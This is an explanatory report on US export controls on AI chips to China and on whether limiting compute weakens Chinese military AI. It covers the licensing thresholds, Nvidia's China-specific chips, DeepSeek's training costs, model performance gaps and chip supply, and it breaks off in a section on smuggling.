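# US export controls on AI chips and the premise that access to compute decides military AI

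## What do the US controls on AI chips restrict, and how have they changed?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The Biden administration presented the restrictions as a way to slow China's military modernisation. The Trump administration has kept them but loosened the limits on some finished chips. In November 2026 it tightened the limits on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The policy is based on the disputed premise that a country with less computing power will field weaker military AI.

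An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most American goods do not need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the items that do, and keeps a separate Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Officials review some applications case by case. Others face a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban in practice because officials refuse unless the applicant shows special grounds. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule.

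AI needs specialized chips because its arithmetic is unusually repetitive. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few such operations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video games, handles thousands at once, and the AI chips of the American company Nvidia descend from it. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Developers use it for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model.

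No single chip can train a leading AI model, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips in data centres. These chips constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Buyers therefore care about both how fast each chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### The October 2022 rules

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 and phased them in over two weeks. The controls work in layers, and the top layer covers finished chips. Exporters needed a licence to send China any processor above a set performance level, or any computer containing one. Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export administration, stressed in a public briefing that the test used only the chip's technical parameters and did not depend on a definition of AI (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

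A separate control covered supercomputers. Even a less advanced chip needed a licence if the exporter knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer. According to the law firm Covington, the rules defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

The equipment controls targeted China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added certain specialised tools to its control list and required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that was bound for a factory in China making advanced chips. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below; memory chips had separate thresholds. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for factories owned by American or allied companies, but applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned ones.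 It also required a licence for parts that Chinese firms might use to build their own chipmaking machines.

American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support those advanced factories, even if no American product was involved, for instance to service a foreign-made machine.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, the controls would have been easy to evade, because Chinese buyers could have ordered from non-American suppliers. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on American tools. The rule also covers advanced chips that a Chinese firm designs and sends abroad for manufacture. A stricter version applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

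### The chip test, with numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that met two conditions.

The first condition set a limit of 4,800 on processing performance, which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each value it handles. Arithmetic on shorter values is faster but less precise, and multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different lengths on one scale, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800. The second condition was an interconnect speed, the total rate of data to and from other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

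Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly over the performance threshold. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the interconnect threshold. The rule therefore covered the A100, along with its much faster successor, the H100, which was well over the thresholds.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the originals apart from a slower interconnect and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more to scientific simulation than to AI. The interconnect dropped to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992, but it no longer met the second condition for restriction, so Nvidia could sell it freely. For about a year, China could legally buy chips that calculated as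 fast as the restricted ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, ended this by dropping the interconnect condition. The old calculation became the "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule also added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density measure, a manufacturer could offer several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to combine.

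Under the new test, a chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier, quoted by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS wanted the lower tier because weaker chips were still useful for training AI with military applications.

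Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fall outside both tiers. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just below 3.2. The H200, which Nvidia designed for the world market, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the upper limit.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
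|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Free | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The H20 computes more slowly than the H100 but has more memory bandwidth, and the removal of the interconnect condition let Nvidia give it a fast link again. It is therefore poor value for training but quite good at inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching the model from memory.

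The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop chips reaching China through them, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

### From memory chips to the H200

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip and that Chinese designers need for their own products. The same update restricted more chipmaking equipment and added new foreign direct product rules.

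In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It also added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models. Exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

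In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, even though the chip was below the published thresholds, and sales stopped. In July the administration reversed course, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

President Trump made a larger exception in December 2025, when he approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with a 25% cut for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, a seller may ship to China no more than half as much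 of a product as it ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Sales to military users are still prohibited.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's strongest chip, the B300, with that of the best chip Nvidia could export to China. The B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high before the change and 3.54 times as high afterwards. The later ratio is the same as under the original 2022 rule because the H200 and the H800 calculate at the same speed. In effect, the decision returned the legal ceiling to where it stood before October 2023, but without the slower interconnect.

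Beijing was slow to accept the offer. In July 2026, Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China began to grant import licences case by case. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

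In the same summer, the US briefly extended its controls from chips to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, and on 30 June it lifted the requirement (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026); HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026)).

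### Chips that Chinese firms use abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, either by buying it through a foreign subsidiary or by renting time on someone else's machines over the internet. Foreign subsidiaries have needed licences since 2023. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for them, and guidance in May 2026 again addressed how the controls apply to them. Renting was the larger gap in the controls, because no chip enters China.

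On 16 November 2026, amid scrutiny of a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restricts remote access by controlling exports of the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips or a little over 200 B300s, a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands of chips used in frontier training.

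The rule adds together the compute a customer uses at linked sites, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the customer over several of them. Taking on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive also triggers the licence requirement, because it is a change of use. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

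Many in Congress want stricter controls. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export control law to cover remote access, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

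### What China may buy in December 2026

Chinese civilian companies may buy Nvidia's H200, AMD's equivalent MI325X, and weaker chips such as the H20 if the seller gets a US licence. For the H200, Beijing must also allow the import. They may not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, because the US still applies a presumption of denial to them, as it does to most of the equipment that a Chinese-owned factory would need to make advanced chips. Chinese firms may still rent compute abroad, but the data centre's chips need a licence above the 12-million threshold.

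Actual sales to China are lower than the law allows. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them.

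## Why did officials expect less compute to mean weaker Chinese military AI?

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its military reasons for the first controls on the day it announced them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. It says China also used them to improve its autonomous military systems and to make its military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. These uses differ widely, and some need far more computing than others.

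Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had set out the wider strategy in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

A fixed export limit widens the gap between the best American chips and those China can buy every year, whereas a sliding scale keeps it roughly constant by raising the limit as American chips improve. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected the gap to widen in this way in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS four days after the rules. He thought the equipment controls went further still.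 In his view, the US was cutting off even older tools for the 14-nanometre production line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

Sullivan's speech also cited the Western restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, which had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He took this as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces in the field. The comparison is loose because Russia was short of ordinary chips for weapons it already had, whereas the China controls left ordinary chips on sale and targeted those used in data centres.

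In August 2022 China held large military exercises near Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island. That month, US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for the A100 and H100. A former official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) denied that the controls were a direct response to the exercises, but said the exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly.

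By April 2023 Sullivan was stressing restraint. In a speech that month, he described "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. He said the controls would cover only technology that could "tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade".

### The argument in four premises

Officials never published their case as a single argument, but it needs four premises:

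1. Militarily important AI needs large amounts of advanced compute.
2. The United States and its allies can deny China that compute.
3. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its military, carries civilian AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so only a country-wide ban works.
4. Better AI yields military power.

If one of these is false, the controls may still hurt Chinese companies, but they will not weaken the PLA the way officials intended.

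Sullivan made the argument more plainly in a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that advanced chips are an input to military and intelligence advantage, and that the US should not supply them to a serious competitor like China, just as it did not give China jet engines or hypersonic missiles.

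Even Sullivan did not think that better AI automatically turned into military power. In October 2024 he warned officers at the National War College that America could have the best models and still lose its advantage to rivals who put theirs to use faster. On the podcast he added that the PLA was probably better placed than the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. If so, an American lead in models is worth less, but the case for denying China chips is also stronger, because a military that adopts AI quickly gets more out of every chip it obtains.

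### Why the ban covers the whole country

Most buyers of AI chips are civilian, so a ban on sales to the Chinese military alone would have cost American companies much less than a countrywide ban. The US had already tried a military-only ban in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Direct sales ended, but according to Allen's article for CSIS, shell companies kept buying the processors for the military, and NUDT built new world-leading supercomputers with the chips it was barred from buying.

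Allen concluded that if China insisted on military-civil fusion, the only realistic way to keep chips from its military was to stop selling them to anyone in China. Sullivan likewise said on The Cognitive Revolution that the US has no meaningful way to enforce a rule that allows chips for one purpose and forbids them for another. A country-wide ban does not stop smuggling, but it makes enforcement simpler because any unlicensed order from China is suspicious, even if the buyer is a shell company that looks like an ordinary civilian customer.

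The Intel case is good evidence that chips leak from civilian buyers to military ones, but much weaker evidence that AI does, because resellers moved the hardware to NUDT and no civilian laboratory had to share a model or lend its engineers. Supporters of the controls often conflate the two. For example, American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* treats any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for its military, on the grounds that the chips either go to the PLA or strengthen the country's leading AI labs. Strengthening the labs helps the PLA only if their work reaches it.

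The January 2026 rule on the H200 again distinguished civilian buyers from military ones. If Allen and Sullivan are right about military-civil fusion, the rule's ban on military sales will not keep the chips from China's military for long.

### Which military uses need advanced compute?

Some analysts doubted from the start that the controls would affect the PLA much. The chipmaking restrictions covered the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and later ones, and weapons mostly use much older chips. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported in October 2022 that the central processor of America's F-35 fighter was about as fast as a consumer chip from 2004, which Intel made with a 90-nanometre process. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that weapons take so long to develop that their designers prefer stable chips from earlier generations. A year later Zhou Chenming,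 a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, said that the PLA's active weapons ran mainly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips and did not need an A100 (South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*).

They were right about the weapons, but the controls were aimed at data-centre chips. The 2022 test applied specifically to chips with fast interconnects, which are useful in data centres but not in missiles. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the South China Morning Post that the controls would affect military work that is "computing intensive", such as training or running frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. Sullivan described the aim in similar terms in 2024.

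The premise about compute therefore has to be tested separately for each military use. It is weakest for target recognition on a drone, where the finished model runs on a small chip aboard the aircraft and advanced chips matter mainly for training. Training can still require a lot of hardware. When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, it discovered that its existing computers were unsuited to modern AI and had to buy large numbers of GPUs, as Allen recounts in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to computing. But Maven produced promising early results in 2017, three years before the A100 existed, so the chips it used would have fallen below the 2022 limit.

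For targeting, a lack of data may constrain the PLA more than a lack of compute, and more chips would not solve that problem. Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a congressional commission that satellites can photograph foreign forces throughout peacetime, which gives developers plenty of training images. But a robotic tank's targeting computer needs examples that resemble combat, and a country that is not at war has few chances to collect them. Satellite images cannot fill the gap, because a model trained on them does not learn to guide a missile.

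The premise that compute decides military AI applies far better to language models for intelligence and planning. These models have to be large to be useful across many subjects, and they need advanced chips both for training and whenever an analyst or staff officer uses them. Sullivan told the War College audience that general-purpose systems cost much more to train and run than the narrow tools that preceded them, and that AI was already changing logistics and intelligence analysis. Zhou accepted that the PLA would want supercomputers and large language models but disagreed about supply, believing that China had developed its own substitute chips.

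Cyber operations, which BIS did not mention in October 2022, have since become one of the better arguments for the premise. According to The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials, who feared that adversaries would use American models to attack the country's government and companies. In June the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign access to Mythos. Mythos is a general-purpose model, so officials were treating frontier AI as a potential weapon in its own right. Their alarm does not show how much a military would gain from such a model, and it concerned foreigners using a model trained in America, which limits on chip exports do not prevent.

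Weapons simulation needs enormous amounts of computing, but much of this work is not AI. Allen notes that GPUs suit both AI and the detailed modelling behind hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, because both break down into many calculations that a chip can do at once. China's main nuclear weapons institute has repeatedly bought American GPUs. The supercomputer rule addresses this work directly and would make sense even if AI had no military value.

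The premise therefore holds for the most general kinds of AI and for simulation, but only loosely for the autonomous weapons on BIS's list. This also affects when the controls could make a difference. In Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis, said the December 2024 controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027, the year by which US intelligence believes Xi Jinping wants the PLA ready for an operation against Taiwan. She thought the main target was probably "capabilities that would be ready in 2035".

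### Can a small yard hold the largest possible lead?

Sullivan's two slogans are compatible in principle. The size of the yard is the number of technologies whose export the US restricts, and the lead is how far ahead the US stays in each. A government could seek the largest possible lead in three technologies and trade freely in everything else.

Controls on compute are difficult to keep narrow because many other technologies depend on compute, and compute itself depends on many others. To keep a large lead in AI chips, BIS had to extend controls to the machines that make them and the parts of those machines. For the same purpose, it later extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, sales to third countries and, in 2026, rented computing.

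*As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) concludes that the slogan in its title describes Biden's technology policy better than the "small yard" ever did, and that pursuing such a lead was never easy to combine with surgical precision. Klumpp and Hensing note that the administration did not clearly define national security or explain what made a technology critical, "perhaps deliberately". They consider the pursuit of a maximum lead reasonable from an American point of view, but found the evidence too patchy to establish whether it had made the country safer. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, is more critical, writing in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* that the small-yard doctrine only "supposedly" governed export policy. He suggests narrowing the yard, defining it clearly and updating its thresholds regularly.

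Sullivan accepts that the "yard" of restricted technologies changed. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rules, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that large language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". Its host, Nathan Labenz, objected that the justification kept changing. Supporters had first wanted to deny China particular military applications, then frontier models, and now hoped only that the US could run ten times as many AI agents. To Labenz, this looked like withholding the general economic benefits of AI. Sullivan answered that the purpose was still a security advantage and that the controls would not deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors. But his answer leaves the boundary unclear, because if the danger is general-purpose AI, the same chips can support a military planning staff or a hospital, and controls on them restrict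 both uses.

In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, the interviewer asked how the administration had chosen between the two slogans. Sullivan cited the risk of Chinese retaliation, the wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and the need to win support from allies, companies and a divided government. An acquaintance in the technology industry had urged him to adopt a "big yard, high fence" that would cover older chips too. Sullivan thought events in 2025 showed that the narrower controls were the right choice, because Trump's 145% tariffs provoked a massive Chinese response that the chip controls had avoided. Most of these considerations have little to do with which chips matter to the PLA. In practice, they limited the lead to what China, the allies and American industry would tolerate.

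### What Sullivan would change

Sullivan concedes that the controls were miscalibrated in some ways. The 2022 interconnect condition, which let Nvidia sell the H800 to China, "didn't make sense", and Chinese firms had time to stockpile chipmaking equipment. He told ChinaTalk that he sometimes wonders whether the US should have used the foreign direct product rule from the start to block equipment sales by allied countries, instead of negotiating with them. That would have kept more machines out of China. He still believes that coercing allies does real long-term damage, but admits that he cannot prove it.

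In 2022 Sullivan ran a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might unfold. Every scenario presumed that the export controls would continue. Tina Nguyen interviewed him for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* in January 2026, after Trump had approved sales of the H200. She asked whether any scenario had allowed for business interests winning out over the government. None had, and Sullivan conceded that this might have been "a failure of imagination".

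The assumption that the limit would stay fixed had some basis, since the first Trump administration had restricted technology sales to China. But the strategy depended heavily on that assumption, because a fixed limit produces a growing lead only for as long as it stays fixed. If Kavanagh is right about 2035, the military benefit was more than a decade away when the controls began, and the limit on finished chips lasted a little over three years.

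## Have the controls held back Chinese AI, and what did DeepSeek show?

The controls can work only if the United States can deny China compute and doing so slows Chinese AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, seemed to refute both assumptions. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Days later, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, as Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many commentators concluded that leading AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips.

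### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published the cost of training V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to process 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so the main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the cluster. To calculate the cost, DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

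| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is the hypothetical cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, which Allen cites, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

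The reported number of chip-hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicts a similar figure, about 2.5 million. The reported figure is still low for a model of this quality. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million hours on the better H100 for comparable or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of V3's saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

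### Were the chips legal?

The H800 was legal to sell to China until the October 2023 rule. According to Allen, officials had expected the 2022 rule to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a substitute. But Nvidia could slow the A100's interconnect after manufacture by blowing fuses on the chip, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it changed the rule.

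Many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips that calculate quickly but exchange data slowly, which supports the company's account of its hardware. V3's chips were therefore probably legal when DeepSeek bought them. High-Flyer had also acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls applied.

The rest of DeepSeek's stock is more doubtful. SemiAnalysis estimated it at about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

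### Two readings of 2025

Critics said DeepSeek showed that the controls had failed or backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes more modestly that even very effective hardware controls cannot completely stop a country's models from improving.

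Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposite case in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as the American leaders of mid-2024 should therefore have cost three or four times less to train by the time V3 appeared. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, a difference he estimated was worth a factor of about two in training cost, so a model up to eight times cheaper would have been on trend. He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions.

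The argument depends on the fourfold rate, which is a guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated a gain of only 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms, but that figure left out hardware and some other savings. Allen quotes an estimate of threefold for algorithms from the research institute Epoch AI, so Amodei's guess is at least reasonable.

Amodei's second argument, which matters more for policy, is that efficiency gains make a lab's chips more valuable. If a new technique halves the cost of training, a lab will usually spend the same money on a better model rather than halve its budget. The lab with the most chips therefore gains the most. DeepSeek published its techniques, so American labs could use them too.

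DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. After R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it had run out of computing capacity.

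These arguments for the controls are not fully consistent. Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not far below those of American labs, since 50,000 chips would be within a factor of two or three of what those labs had. If so, the controls had hardly begun to constrain DeepSeek when it trained V3. V3 is then weak evidence for either side, because it shows little about how a Chinese lab performs when it is short of chips. Liang's complaint makes most sense as a worry about later, larger models.

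The claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive is also only partly right. The slow interconnect probably influenced which techniques its engineers worked on. But High-Flyer was obsessed with fast, efficient computing before the controls, as trading firms tend to be, and American labs were working on the same efficiency gains.

Both sides of this debate had money at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needs scarce AI chips. Allen points out that any chip Nvidia sold to China during the shortage would have left one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly American ones. Nvidia, which opposed tighter limits, earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

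### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is the better guide because it committed to its set of tests in advance and developers cannot train on unpublished questions.

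The gap may be shrinking in cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been six to ten months.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a public ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstated China's progress, since a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed K3 significantly below the latest leading models on cyber tasks.

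News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which is much less informative. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April 2026. Yet ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6% as the smallest ever. The two figures use different scales. Percentage gaps also depend on how hard the tests are, because all good models score about the same on easy ones.

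Chinese developers have stayed roughly four to eight months behind on most careful measures, and the gap has not grown since 2023. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss anything stronger that a lab keeps for itself. They also leave out how many copies of its best model a country can run, which depends much more directly on chips than the model's quality does.

### The gap in chips

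The difference in computing power is far larger. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be wider than three to one because the chips in the United States are faster. China's projected total consisted of about 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million weaker Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million Huawei chips.

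This was a forecast, and it has errors in both directions. It assumed Nvidia would deliver chips to China through 2025, but the US government stopped H20 sales that April. On the other hand, it left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Harithas argues that the total number of chips each country has matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of them in one place to train a leading model. He thought China could already build a training cluster as large as the biggest American one of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps one several times larger. That would explain how Chinese models stay close to American ones despite the chip shortage. He expects this approach to fail around 2030 if training a single model then requires millions of chips.

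Amodei had set a similar test in 2025, asking whether China could get "millions of chips" by 2026 or 2027. By Harithas's projection, China already had millions, most of them weak, so counting chips is no longer enough to answer that question.

Much depends on Huawei, whose Ascend 910C delivers roughly 60% of an H100's performance in inference. But DeepSeek reportedly found Ascend chips unattractive for training, and their software is unreliable. Many early Ascend chips were made outside China. Officials told Allen that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, for shell companies acting for Huawei. Each 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the units fail during assembly, so the dies would yield some 750,000 chips.

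At home, Huawei relies on SMIC. In early 2025, only about 20% of the Ascend dies SMIC made were fully functional, according to Allen's sources, although the Financial Times reported 40%. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year. At 80 dies per wafer and a 20% success rate, that would yield 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 chips before assembly losses. This assumes every wafer goes to Ascend chips, which Allen thought unlikely because Huawei needs the same production lines for its phones and other products. He still expected Huawei to expand Ascend production dramatically. Output also depends on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls.

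DeepSeek's experience suggests that Huawei's Ascend chips were not an easy substitute. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* attributes the delays in R2, the planned successor to R1, partly to American export rules and limited chip supply, and partly to Beijing's pressure to use Ascend chips.

It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. CAISI tested the finished model on Nvidia's H200 and B200, but it chose those chips itself, so they are not evidence of what DeepSeek used.

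### Smuggling and rented compute

Allen reports that in 2024 journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than $100 million. BIS had fewer than 600 employees to police all American exports of sensitive technology.

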